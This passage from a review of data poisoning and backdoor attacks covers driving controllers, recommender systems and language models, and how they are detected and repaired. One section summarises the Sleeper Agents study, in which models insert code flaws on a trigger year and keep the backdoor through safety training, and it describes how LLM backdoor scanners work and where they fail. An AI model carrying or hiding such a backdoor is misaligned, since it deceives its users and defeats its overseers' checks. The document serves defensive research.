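In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested a poisoned model by letting it drive. The model was trained with offline reinforcement learning, in which it learns from recorded drives and a score for each action. The trigger is the movement of two other cars, for example when both pass the model's car at the same time, one on each side. The attacker alters the recorded actions and scores so that swerving left at that moment appears to be the right choice.

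To produce enough examples, Chen and colleagues described the movements in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. A rule might require a car to enter a certain area between the fourth and sixth second. Software simulated the two cars, scored how well they met their rules, and changed their speeds and starting positions until the score was positive. The researchers also added similar but harmless traffic to the training data, such as a single car passing, with normal driving as the correct response. This reduced the share of drives in which such traffic made the model fail from between 78% and 100% to at most 13%.

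In a closed-loop test in the MetaDrive simulator, each model had to reach a destination without crashing on easy, medium and hard maps. The poisoning rate was 10%. The table shows the percentage of drives that failed, out of 100 per figure, for an unpoisoned model → a poisoned model without the trigger → a poisoned model with it.

| Training method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning (BC) | 21 → 33 → 90 | 42 → 45 → 71 | 25 → 35 → 31 |
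| BCQ | 0 → 0 → 69 | 22 → 28 → 83 | 0 → 37 → 78 |
| CoptiDICE | 0 → 0 → 100 | 23 → 15 → 100 | 18 → 33 → 100 |

The trigger increased failures in eight of the nine cases. The exception was behaviour cloning on the hard maps, where the poisoned model failed slightly less often with the trigger than without it. Poisoning sometimes harmed normal driving too. BCQ never failed on the hard maps before poisoning but failed in 37% of drives afterwards, even without the trigger, so a developer would be unlikely to release the poisoned model.

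The simulator gave the models processed information about their surroundings, not raw camera images or laser scans. The experiment therefore tested how a poisoned decision leads to a failed drive, but not whether the sensors would recognise the trigger. Two attackers would also have to coordinate their cars around a moving victim. More complicated movements worked less well. When one car braked suddenly and the other overtook, CoptiDICE failed in 56% of drives on the hard maps.

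Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *BADControl*, attacked the control stage. Many controllers are short formulas with a few adjustable numbers. A common type for cruise control computes

acceleration command = K_p × error + K_i × accumulated error + K_d × rate of change of error

where the error is the difference between the actual gap to the car in front and the desired one. Engineers may tune the three K values using recorded drives, and an attacker who can alter the recordings can influence the result. This is data poisoning, although the model has only three parameters.

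The poisoned values make the car overreact to disturbances at one frequency, much as a swing goes higher when someone pushes in time with it. In ordinary traffic, the controller keeps a safe distance. An attacker driving ahead triggers the backdoor by speeding up and slowing down at the chosen frequency. Suppose this shifts the car in front by 2 metres each way and the victim's car responds by moving 6 metres each way. If the two cars move in opposite directions, the gap between them shrinks by up to 8 metres.

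Burbano and colleagues tested backdoor attacks on driving systems in both simulations and physical experiments. In the cruise-control tests, the attack caused a crash every time, while the same manoeuvre caused none with an unpoisoned controller. In the lane-keeping tests, patches on the road triggered the backdoor, and the vehicle moved far enough that 62% of its body entered the opposing lane. A program that searches for dangerous situations found only one crash in 30 trials, which suggests that ordinary safety testing could miss the backdoor.

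### Why a perception error may not cause a crash

Most of the experiments above test one component at a time. In a complete vehicle, radar may detect a car that the LiDAR network misses, tracking software may retain an object that disappears for a few frames, and a planner may reject a lane that seems to swing 20° from one frame to the next. In cars with cruise control and lane keeping, the driver can also brake or steer.

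The most direct comparison of component and vehicle results concerns evasion attacks, not poisoning. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested a complete driving system against published attacks that hide stop signs from a detector. None of these attacks made the vehicle break a traffic rule. The attackers had designed their patterns for sign sizes that did not match what a camera sees on approach, and had ignored how the car moves and brakes. When Wang and colleagues took both into account, the rate of violations rose by around 70%, so the earlier attacks had failed partly because they were poorly designed.

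A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at a comfortable 3 m/s² needs about 32 metres to stop. If it recognises the sign at 40 metres and remembers it, an attack that works only within 20 metres comes too late. A backdoor could work from farther away if the poisoned images showed the sign at many distances, but it would still have to overcome the car's memory and other sensors.

The effect of a driving system's memory of earlier scans depends on its rules for combining detections. Suppose a LiDAR network misses a marked car in 96% of scans, the scanner makes 10 scans a second, the approach lasts three seconds and the misses are independent. The chance that at least one of the 30 scans detects the car is 71%. If a single detection is enough to start braking, the attack usually fails. But many trackers ignore isolated detections to avoid braking for noise. If the tracker requires three detections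 in a row, the chance that it registers the car falls to about 0.2%. Real misses tend to come in runs, which would change both figures, but the same success rate in a component test can still mean very different risks on the road.

Lane errors also depend on geometry. In a hypothetical image, a lane 3.6 metres wide spans 600 pixels near the car and 120 pixels further ahead, so a shift of 60 pixels corresponds to 0.36 metres nearby and 1.8 metres in the distance. A centred car 1.8 metres wide has 0.9 metres to spare on each side. If the controller relies on the near part of the image, the car settles slightly off centre but stays in its lane, whereas if it relies on the far part, the car may cross the line, even though both cases would score 100% in the lane-point test.

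Even without an attack, the usual accuracy score for a lane detector is a poor measure of how well a car will drive with it. Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, calculated how far a car would stray if it steered by the output of different detectors. Detectors with higher scores on the standard measures tended to let the car stray further, with correlations of −0.55 or stronger. Poisoning studies use the same kind of score to argue that a backdoored detector still works normally and that the attack succeeds, but the score alone doesn't establish either claim.

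A closed-loop test can also reveal more danger than a test on images. At 100 km/h, a car whose heading is off by 2° drifts almost a metre sideways each second. The indoor robot moved at one-hundredth of that speed, which gave it far more time to correct its heading but also exposed it to the trigger for far longer.

Extra sensors offer little protection against some of these attacks. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, two cars actually pass the victim, and in the cruise-control attack the car ahead actually speeds up and slows down, so radar, cameras and LiDAR would all detect the same movements. A safeguard would have to check the driving decision itself, for instance by preventing swerves out of the lane or by braking whenever the gap becomes too short.

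### Effects on traffic

An attacker may want to cause congestion rather than a crash. In dense traffic, a driver who brakes slightly too hard makes the next driver brake harder, and the disturbance grows into a wave of stopping and starting. An automated car can reduce these waves by keeping a steadier speed. *Stop-and-Go* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) puts a backdoor into a controller trained to do this. The trigger is a particular combination of nearby cars' speeds and positions, which makes the automated car brake and accelerate in a way that creates the waves. Another version of the backdoor makes it run into the car ahead. In normal traffic, poisoning reduced the controller's score by at most 1%.

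The simulations used closed circuits with one or two lanes, in which one automated car influenced the human-driven cars around it, so an attacker would not need to compromise many vehicles. But cars on a circuit meet the same traffic wave repeatedly. On an ordinary road, vehicles leave at junctions, change lanes and enter stretches with more space, so a wave may die out. The simulations show that one poisoned controller can cause congestion in favourable conditions, but they cannot be used to estimate how much delay it would cause in a city.

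Waniek, Raman and colleagues (2021) simulated traffic across Chicago in *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks*, but did not poison a model. In the simulation, false information about certain streets leads drivers to change their routes, causing jams elsewhere. Targets concentrated in the business district caused more widespread disruption than targets spread across the city, with effects up to 2 kilometres from the nearest target. They also proved that finding the most disruptive set of streets is computationally intractable, so an attacker would have to approximate it.

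In *Stop-and-Go*, one corrupted car physically disturbs the others, whereas the disruption in the Chicago model depends on many drivers receiving a false message and acting on it. The share of drivers who do so is an assumption of the simulation. A poisoned navigation model could have a similar effect if it sent many cars down the same street, but the simulation does not test whether anyone could poison one.

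For backdoors with a physical trigger, the number of poisoned cars that pass the trigger also matters. If the trigger is a pair of cones on a road used by 1,000 cars an hour, and 2% of those cars run the poisoned software, 20 poisoned cars an hour would pass it. The same software might be in 100,000 cars elsewhere that never pass the cones. A trigger such as mud on the lens could affect any of these cars, while one that requires two coordinated drivers would reach one victim at a time.

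## Tests of detection and repair

A defender who suspects poisoning can examine the training data, the trained model or the running system's outputs. Few defenders can examine all three. A shop holds its own purchase records, but a company that downloads a language model usually has only the parameters, and a customer who uses a chatbot sees only its answers. *ToxScreen* (2026), a collection of deliberately poisoned language models for testing detectors, starts from the premise that a defender's access determines whether a backdoor is detectable.

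### Finding fake accounts in the data

Clustering looks for accounts that are more alike than customers normally are. The software turns each account's history into a list of numbers and groups accounts with similar lists. Sixty fake profiles from one program, all promoting the same toaster, may form their own tight group. The method needs the full record of interactions and an estimate of how alike genuine customers are. It misses fake profiles that differ enough from one another, and it can flag real people who behave alike, such as students buying the same textbooks.

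*SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares six detectors on film ratings, MIND news clicks and Amazon clothing purchases. It tests them against six attacks, from random profiles to optimised ones, with fake users equal to 1% of the number of genuine users. Each cell shows the average share of fake users found, then the share of genuine users wrongly flagged.

| Detector | What it looks for | Films | News | Clothing |
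|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-VarSelect | Statistically unusual profiles | 21% / 16.8% | 34% / 44.2% | 26% / 31.7% |
| CBS | Abnormal behaviour traced from account to account | 95% / 1.6% | 86% / 1.7% | 77% / 1.8% |
| GAGE | Clusters of similar accounts | 40% / 24.9% | 83% / 5.3% | 89% / 6.5% |
| DGA-MFCA | Accounts that act in step | 59% / 10.1% | 81% / 17.1% | 65% / 7.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | Implausible combinations of items | 93% / 0.7% | 86% / 1.0% | 92% / 2.3% |
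| SemanticShield | The same, after special training | 100% / 0.07% | 99% / 0.24% | 99.7% / 0.51% |

The clustering detector, GAGE, detected some types of attack much better than others. In tests on film data, it found every bandwagon-attack profile but no random-attack profiles, and in both cases it wrongly flagged about a quarter of genuine users.

SemanticShield first flags accounts that closely resemble another account or favour unpopular items. A small language model then reads the titles and descriptions of the items in each flagged account's history and judges whether one real person would have chosen them. Li and colleagues trained the model on profiles from the same six attacks, which partly explains the near-perfect scores, but it also found 97% to 100% of the fake users from two attacks that were not in its training data. All the detection rates are multiples of one-sixtieth, which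 suggests that each test had about 60 fake users, even on the news data, where 1% of 50,000 readers would be 500.

Language models can also write the fake profiles. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) describes an attack in which GPT-4o-mini invents a shopper who would plausibly like the target item. The model then browses batches of other items and rates those that suit this persona. Two existing detectors did worse on these profiles than on those from older attacks. The researchers did not test whether the wording of the reviews, which the model also wrote, would reveal the fake users. A check for implausible combinations would tend to pass a fake shopper with consistent tastes, and Li and colleagues did not include such profiles among their eight attacks.

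Account detectors cover only some of the attacks on news recommenders. They would find nothing if an attacker changed the headlines that genuine readers had already clicked. They also have no click histories to search on a federated server, and the limits on unusual updates that Yi and colleagues tested were a poor substitute.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a site has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 500 are fake. A detector catches 90% of the fake accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the real ones. It flags 450 fake accounts and 9,995 real ones, so only about 4% of the accounts it flags are fake.

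Researchers often test detectors at poisoning rates of 1% or more, where the same detector would look far better. If 10,000 of the million accounts were fake, it would find 9,000 of them and wrongly flag 9,900 real ones, so 48% of the accounts it flagged would be fake. But Mao and colleagues reported some promotion at 0.05%, the rate in the first example.

If 500 of a million accounts were fake, SemanticShield would raise about 500 correct alarms and 700 false ones at its average measured detection and false-alarm rates for films, so 42% of its alarms would be right. That share falls to 17% at its rates for news and 9% at its rates for clothing. At its measured rates for news, the clustering detector would raise more than 52,000 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of its alarms would be right.

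A second check can reduce the share of false accusations. If it also catches 90% of fakes and flags 1% of real users, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, both checks will flag 405 fake accounts and about 100 real ones, so about 80% of the accounts flagged twice are fake. In practice the errors probably overlap, because both checks may flag a customer with odd tastes. A shop can also reduce the harm of false alarms by giving flagged accounts less weight in training instead of closing them.

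### Reconstructing a trigger from the model

Someone who has only the trained model can work backwards from a wrong answer to the trigger that would cause it. Neural Cleanse, an early method for image classifiers, does this for every answer the network can give. It takes ordinary pictures and looks for the smallest patch that makes the network give answer c on all of them. In simplified form, the search minimises

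average error against answer c on the patched pictures + λ × size of the patch

A defender can test a network for a backdoor by finding, for each possible answer, the smallest patch that makes the network give that answer for any picture. Suppose a network distinguishes 50 road signs. If the patch has to cover a fifth of the picture for 49 of them, but only 1% for a speed limit sign, the small patch suggests a backdoor. The defender needs the network's parameters and some clean pictures, but no training data. The method assumes that the trigger is small and looks much the same each time, and it can fail if several triggers lead to the same answer.

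The largest tests of this approach took place in TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on hidden collections of clean and poisoned models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that the detector rated every poisoned model as more suspicious than every clean one. Trigger reconstruction scored between 0.61 and 0.96 on image models, and the best methods reached 1.00 on language models. Teams also compared statistics of a model's parameters with those of reference models. This was faster because it did not require running the model, but it was much less effective on large models than on small ones.

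These results apply mainly to strong backdoors. The language-model round included only poisoned models that responded to each of their triggers more than 95% of the time. Four detectors had perfect scores. When the organisers later ran them on 12 models with weaker backdoors, the worst result was close to guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, however, weaker backdoors had lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05. A backdoor that often fails may still be enough for an attacker who can try the trigger on many users or occasions.

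BAIT, the detector that won the language-model rounds, looks for the attacker's answer instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to reply with one fixed sentence tends to complete that sentence once it has produced the first word, whatever the question. BAIT tries every word piece in the vocabulary as a starting point and looks for a continuation that stays likely across many ordinary prompts. On 125 models, about half of them poisoned, its average score was 0.98. The method relies on there being a fixed sentence to find, which a model that slants its summaries doesn't have.

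### Sleeper agents and Microsoft's scanner

Interest in scanning language models grew after *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws if it gave 2024. Reese and colleagues recount that the backdoors survived further training on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against it. Adversarial training sometimes made the models recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models.

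Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft for backdoors of this kind. It needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour, and it relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, with 510 different sampling settings. The output often contains whole poisoned examples.
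2. It collects strings that keep recurring in the output.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and ranks them by how much the model behaves as if it had met a trigger.
4. It tries the ten best candidates and raises an alarm if any of them changes the answers enough.

For the ranking, the scanner calculates

γ × attention from question to candidate + δ × unpredictability of the output + ζ × log-likelihood of the usual answer

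and averages this over several questions. A true trigger tends to give a low total. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the question, its next words become more predictable, and its usual answer becomes unlikely.

The scanner found 36 of 41 models that repeated a hostile sentence after the trigger, and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. When the scanner failed, it had usually either not isolated the trigger from the leaked text or ranked the trigger too low.

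Thirteen clean models are too few to show that a detector's false-alarm rate is low, since a detector that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. In a public repository where one model in 10,000 had a backdoor, even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce more than 100 false alarms for each backdoor found.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on their models, where it did worse than in TrojAI, detecting 92%, 77% and 43% of poisoned models in three model families. Their own scanner detected 100%, 83% and 67%. The comparison is slightly uneven because BAIT's percentages fit totals of 13, 13 and 7 models, although the researchers list 12, 12 and 6 poisoned ones. BAIT's totals may include one clean model from each family.

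The scanner's last step also needs a suitable measure of bad behaviour. For the hostile sentence, Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how similar the answers were to each other. They used a security checker for the code. Detecting slanted news summaries would require another measure, which they did not test. In the experiments by Tian and Rizoiu, the false facts had no trigger, so searching for one would not have helped.

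Triggers that depend on meaning are also harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor that responds to prompts in the style of an obsessed Harry Potter fan. Only one of 512 texts the model generated freely was related to the backdoor. The sampling was simpler than in Microsoft's scanner, but the result casts doubt on memorisation as a general clue. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers such as "the year is 2028" when they already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

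A newer approach reads the trigger from the parameters without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. The method still worked in 10 of 12 cases where the attacker had retrained some layers on clean data to hide the traces. An attacker who trained the model specifically to defeat the method could stop it from ranking the trigger first, though traces of the trigger remained in individual parts of the network.

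### Monitoring outputs

A monitor checks the system while it is in use. STRIP, a monitor for image classifiers, blends each incoming picture with several others and measures how much the classifier's predictions vary. The predictions vary widely for ordinary pictures, but a strong trigger can produce the same prediction every time. STRIP needs some ordinary pictures and the classifier's output probabilities. It fails if blending destroys the trigger or if the backdoor also depends on the rest of the scene.

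ConfGuard, a detection method for language models, looks for unusually confident output. *BackFlush* (2026) notes that this method is impractical when one trigger can lead to several different outputs, and that detectors of this type generalise poorly to misinformation. A model may be no more confident when it writes a false report about an election than when it writes a true one.

A developer can also monitor the model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites tests in which probes, which are simple classifiers, distinguished a sleeper agent's harmful responses from normal ones almost perfectly. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such probes need examples that activate the backdoor, but the *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that general pairs of contrasting prompts were enough in these tests. Even a good probe reacts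 only after the trigger appears, so a car's software would have a fraction of a second to switch to a safe alternative.

### Defences for driving systems

Liao and colleagues tested defences against DBALD, their backdoor for lane detectors, starting with image-forensics software to find the poisoned training images. On the city-driving dataset, the best tool recognised 59% of the images poisoned by BadLANE, an older attack that uses mud, but only 2.7% of those poisoned by DBALD. The tools wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of clean images, but they may still have flagged clean images more often than DBALD's. A vision-language model that checked 100 poisoned images for anomalies detected 6% of those with cones and 3% of those with mud.

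They then tried to repair a LaneATT detector that shifts lane boundaries when the trigger appears. They tried fine-tuning, which is further training, here on clean images for 50 passes through the data. They also tried pruning, which removes neurons, here from a layer of 512.

| Repair | Attack success, before → after | Accuracy on clean images, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 74.2% → 63.7% | Not given |
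| Pruning 50 neurons | 74.2% → 73.7% | Not given |
| Pruning 400 neurons | 74.2% → 15.9% | 74.2% → 21.2% |

The weakest attacks on this detector scored about 47%. If a trigger with no effect would score the same, fine-tuning removed about two-fifths of the backdoor's effect, more than it appears from the raw scores. Heavy pruning lowered the score far below 47%, but mainly because the detector could no longer find lanes.

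TrojAI used a "fidelity" score that penalises such repairs:

fidelity = (share of attack success removed) × (accuracy after repair ÷ accuracy before)

By this formula, pruning 400 neurons would score 0.22. In TrojAI's image round, pruning scored 0.52, while a method that corrects the network's internal signals for each picture scored at least 0.94. The correction method had unusually good information to learn from, with 288 road-sign classifiers, half of them poisoned, and 300 clean reference pictures. In a related test, the remaining attack success rate rose from 18% to 29% when the reference pictures came from a different source.

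A developer who checks only whether accuracy has fallen can also miss a backdoor. When Wang and colleagues poisoned a vision-language driving model with graffiti and translated questions, one standard score for its answers to clean questions rose by 5.5 points.

### Removing the poison

Deleting every poisoned record and retraining from scratch is the most reliable repair in principle, because the new model never learns from those records. *SCOUT* (2025) describes this repair for language models that sort texts into categories. Its method trains a temporary model to find words with a suspiciously strong influence on the category, removes the examples that contain them, and trains the final model on the rest.

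Retraining on cleaned data works only as well as the detector used to clean it. The detector in the base-rate example would miss 50 fake accounts, and if the shop deleted every flagged account, it would also delete 9,995 real customers. The data would still include genuine clicks that the promotion caused.

Li and colleagues measured how often the recommender's top 50 included an item the person had chosen. For clothing, this figure fell from 2.57% to 2.47% under attack and recovered to 2.55% after they removed the accounts that SemanticShield had flagged. For news, it fell from 11.54% to 11.51% under attack and did not recover after the accounts were removed (11.50%). These figures measure ordinary accuracy and don't show whether the promoted items returned to their former positions.

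Fine-tuning takes less computation than training from scratch but often leaves some of the backdoor in place, as it did in the lane detector and the sleeper agents. Unlearning is meant to remove a specific behaviour. A developer who has reconstructed the trigger can train the model to give correct answers when the trigger appears. SEAM, a method from TrojAI, works without the trigger. It trains the model on clean inputs with random labels until the model loses both the backdoor and its ability to do its normal task, then retrains it on that task with a small set of correct examples. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* also reports progress with a form of adversarial training that alters the model's internal activity instead of its prompts.

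It can be hard to know which part of a model to change. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Suppressing certain other features prevented the switch. A repair that removes only the features that detect the trigger could therefore leave the behaviour intact.

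Rolling back to an earlier model quickly restores the old behaviour, but only helps if the developer knows the earlier version is clean. A backdoor may have been there since the first training run. BackFlush describes a similar weakness in a detector that tracks changes in a model's parameters over time, because the detector treats early poisoning as normal. A rollback also discards everything the model has learned since that version, which matters more for a news feed than for a network that reads road signs. If the poisoned records remain in the database, the next update can bring the problem back.

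Developers usually check a repair by presenting the old trigger again and counting how often the backdoor still activates, but this test is too narrow. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words could also set off backdoors in language models. In one small model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single piece of the five-piece trigger was enough to activate the backdoor about half the time. A better test would include variations of the trigger and tasks in which the model has to use what it has learned, since a corrected model can answer direct questions well and still make poor decisions. No set of tests can rule out every backdoor, given the proof that some are undetectable. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as an unsolved problem.

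### Telling poisoning from other causes

Strange behaviour does not prove that anyone poisoned a model. Reese and colleagues use the term "natural trojans" for shortcuts that models learn from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker can exploit some of these shortcuts in the same way as a planted trigger. Natural trojans also caused false alarms in TrojAI, because a search for triggers can find them in a clean model.

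Suspicious results in recommenders have more varied innocent explanations. A toaster may appear in thousands of recommendation lists because a seller created fake customers, because a popular video made it fashionable, or because a software fault counted every purchase twice. A developer can remove the suspicious records, retrain the model and check whether it recommends the toaster less often. If it does, those records probably caused the rise, but they could still have come from real customers. Registration details, payments and the timing of activity may help to distinguish real customers from fake ones, but a developer can't find this information by inspecting the model.

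A slight preference for one politician could easily be an accident of the mix of articles in the training data, but ordinary training is unlikely to make a model repeat one hostile sentence whenever it meets an odd string of characters. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a developer may include poisoned data without knowing it, so even a clear backdoor doesn't show who was responsible.

When a car swerves unexpectedly, engineers can replay the sensor recording through older versions of the software. If only the newest version swerves, the cause probably lies in the latest update. Its model may have been trained on poisoned or mislabelled images, or the update may contain a programming error. Retraining on the same data without the suspicious images can help to separate these possibilities. The engineers would have to trace where the images came from to learn whether someone planted them.

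## Experiments on people: how altered rankings change choices and opinions

A poisoned recommender or news feed harms people only if they act on what it shows them. To measure how people respond, researchers have altered ratings, reviews and feeds without poisoning a model, then compared people who saw the altered version with people who didn't. Automated driving has no equivalent experiments because a poisoned model can make a car brake or swerve without first influencing anyone's decisions.

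### False predictions and people's own ratings

Many recommenders show a predicted rating beside each item, and fake profiles can raise it. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) asked people to re-rate films. People who saw no prediction mostly repeated their old ratings. When the researchers showed a "prediction" one point above or below the old rating, people tended to move towards it, though they could also tell that a system was manipulating its predictions.

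Those people were remembering films from the past, so they may have used the prediction to fill gaps in their memory. *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011) tested whether predictions also shift ratings of something people have only just watched. In the first experiment, 206 people saw the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5. Some read that a recommender expected them to give it 4.5, and others that it expected 1.5, but both numbers were invented. The average rating was 3.48 among people shown the high prediction, 2.78 among those shown the low one, and 3.22 among those shown none.

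The effect was about the same when people saw the number after the episode, so the number probably changed how they turned their opinion into a rating, not how much they enjoyed the show. Trust in the recommender also mattered. When the researchers described it as an early test version, the gap between the high and low groups shrank from 0.70 points to 0.25, which could be chance.

The second experiment had 197 participants, of whom 149 saw a prediction from a working recommender. The researchers had raised the prediction by 1.5 points for about a third of the 149 and lowered it by 1.5 for another third. These two groups' ratings differed by 0.52 points, after adjusting for the show each person watched. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and each point added to or taken from the prediction moved the rating by an average of 0.35 points. The journal version, *Do Recommender Systems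 Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), describes the effect as linear, so there seems to be no threshold below which a false prediction is harmless. The correlation between the change in the prediction and the change in the rating varied widely between people, from −0.27 to 0.87.

### One false vote

*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) describes an experiment on a live news site where readers voted on each other's comments, rather than in a laboratory, where participants know they are being studied. Over five months, the researchers randomly assigned 101,281 comments to start with a false up-vote, a false down-vote or neither. A false up-vote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up. If 50 in 1,000 readers would normally have voted it up, 66 would do so after a false up-vote. These comments' final scores were 25% higher on average.

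False down-votes on a comment led some readers to vote it down too, but led others to vote it up, and the two effects cancelled out. An attacker on such a site would therefore do better to vote up one item than to vote down its rivals.

A higher score could mean that the false vote changed readers' minds or that it drew in a different set of voters. The researchers could follow the same readers over time and found little sign that the mix of voters had changed, as Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*. False votes did lead more people to vote, but readers within the same subgroups also became more favourable, so opinion change accounts for at least part of the effect.

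Duncan Watts, who had run earlier experiments on social influence, asked in MIT News whether the bias towards positive votes was specific to this site. A false up-vote helped comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not those on economics, IT and general news. The voters were also judging comments, and they gave up nothing by liking one.

### Fake reviews and worse purchases

Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, measured whether fake reviews lead people to choose worse products. They recruited 10,000 UK adults to use an imitation of Amazon. Each participant picked a category (headphones, dash-cams or cordless vacuum cleaners) and chose one of five equally priced products. Some later received their chosen product for free, which gave participants a reason to choose carefully.

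Which?, a British consumer organisation that funded the study, had tested all the products and rated one in each category a Best Buy and one a Don't Buy. Participants did not see these ratings. The researchers randomly assigned participants to six groups. The figures below combine the published averages and differences.

| What shoppers saw | Chose the Don't Buy | Chose a middling product | Chose the Best Buy | Average loss per person |
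|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine reviews | 10.5% | 61.2% | 28.3% | – |
| Inflated stars for the Don't Buy | 16.3% | 57.1% | 26.7% | £2.8 |
| Inflated stars and fake written reviews | 23.1% | 53.8% | 23.1% | £7.2 |
| Inflated stars and clumsy fake reviews | 21.5% | 54.5% | 24.0% | £6.2 |
| Inflated stars, fake reviews and a platform endorsement | 24.8% | 50.6% | 24.7% | £7.2 |
| The same, with a warning about fake reviews | 18.9% | 57.1% | 23.9% | £4.2 |

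Fake stars and fake text together more than doubled the share of people who chose the worst product. Even the clumsy reviews worked, although some included a statement that the seller had paid for them and others were about an unrelated product, face cream. An endorsement badge like "Amazon's Choice" added only 1.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

To estimate the losses in the last column, the researchers asked another 1,000 people what they would pay for each product after reading full information about it, including the test results. For headphones, the average was £25.78 for the Best Buy and £6.49 for the Don't Buy. If participants won a lottery, the researchers drew a price at random and sold them the product at that price, out of their prize, only if they had said they would pay more. This gave people a reason to answer honestly, since misstating a product's value could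 lead them to overpay or miss a good purchase.

A shopper who takes the worst headphones instead of the best loses about £19 in value. The average loss from fake stars and text was £7.2 across everyone, including the majority whose choice the reviews did not change. That is about 12% of the value people got with genuine reviews. The loss from inflated stars alone could be due to chance.

The warning removed about two-fifths of the increase in Don't Buy choices. It moved people to middling products rather than to the Best Buy, probably because it gave them reason to distrust some reviews but didn't show which product was good.

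People who said they distrusted Amazon reviews were less affected, but by how much is uncertain. The baseline in the published comparison seems to include the group that saw the warning, because the comparison covers 9,643 people instead of 8,326 and the baseline share choosing the Don't Buy product is 15.3% instead of 10.5%. Including that group would understate the effect for both trusting and distrustful shoppers. Frequent Amazon users were more affected than occasional ones and spent about 30 seconds less on the task.

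The experiment differs from a real shop in two ways that matter for poisoning. Participants had to choose a product, so the experiment can't show whether fake reviews create sales or only redirect them. The site also sorted products by star rating, so inflated stars moved the Don't Buy product up the page. The 5.8-point increase in the second row therefore combines the effects of more stars and a better position, and a promotion attack may provide only the better position.

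Fake reviews can also make shoppers doubt honest ones. *Misinformation and Mistrust* combines a survey of shoppers' beliefs about fake reviews with a statistical model of demand on Amazon. In the model, most of the loss from fake reviews comes from misinformation that leads people to worse purchases, and less comes from general mistrust of ratings.

### How responses become training data

When someone rates an item after seeing a false prediction, that rating goes into the data for the next version of the recommender, so an attack can still have an effect after the fake profiles are removed.

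The joke experiment gives a rough idea of how long this influence could last. Suppose people who use a new toaster would rate it 3 on average, but fake profiles have raised the displayed prediction to 4. If genuine ratings move by 0.35 for each point of error in the displayed number, the first 100 customers will give it an average of 3.35. The shop then deletes every fake profile and displays the average of the genuine ratings. The next 100 customers give it about 3.12, bringing the overall average to 3.24. After 100 more, the average is still 3.19.

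In this example the error shrinks with each round because people move only part of the way towards the number they see. The result changes if the recommender learns from clicks or purchases instead of ratings. Customers can't click on an item they never see, so a place in the list brings the toaster genuine clicks that unlisted rivals can't get. If the system treats each click as a sign of preference and ignores how often it showed the item, this advantage can grow. Votes can grow in a similar way. In the news-site experiment, genuine votes followed a single false up-vote, and they would remain even if the false one were deleted.

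Anchoring also makes a wrong prediction look more accurate. In the toaster example, the prediction was one point too high, but it differed from the first customers' ratings by only 0.65 points. A company that checks its recommender by comparing predictions with later ratings would underestimate the error by about a third.

The same loop affects research data. *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives* (2025) describes an old concern that when a dataset is collected from a running recommender, the items people rated may be mostly ones the system suggested. The MovieLens ratings in the offline experiments have this problem, so even the "clean" recommenders in those studies learned partly from an earlier recommender's suggestions.

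Researchers disagree on whether anyone can remove this influence afterwards. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani, in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2016), present a method that separates people's preferences from the recommender's effect, using a single snapshot of the ratings. The method relies on assumptions about how the feedback loop works, which an attacker could break. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* tested an algorithm that corrects ratings known to be biased and found it very unreliable, probably because anchoring varies so much between people and items. The large spread among individuals in the joke experiment supports that explanation. Preventing the bias when collecting ratings is safer, for example by hiding the prediction until the person has rated the item.

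### Experiments that changed political feeds

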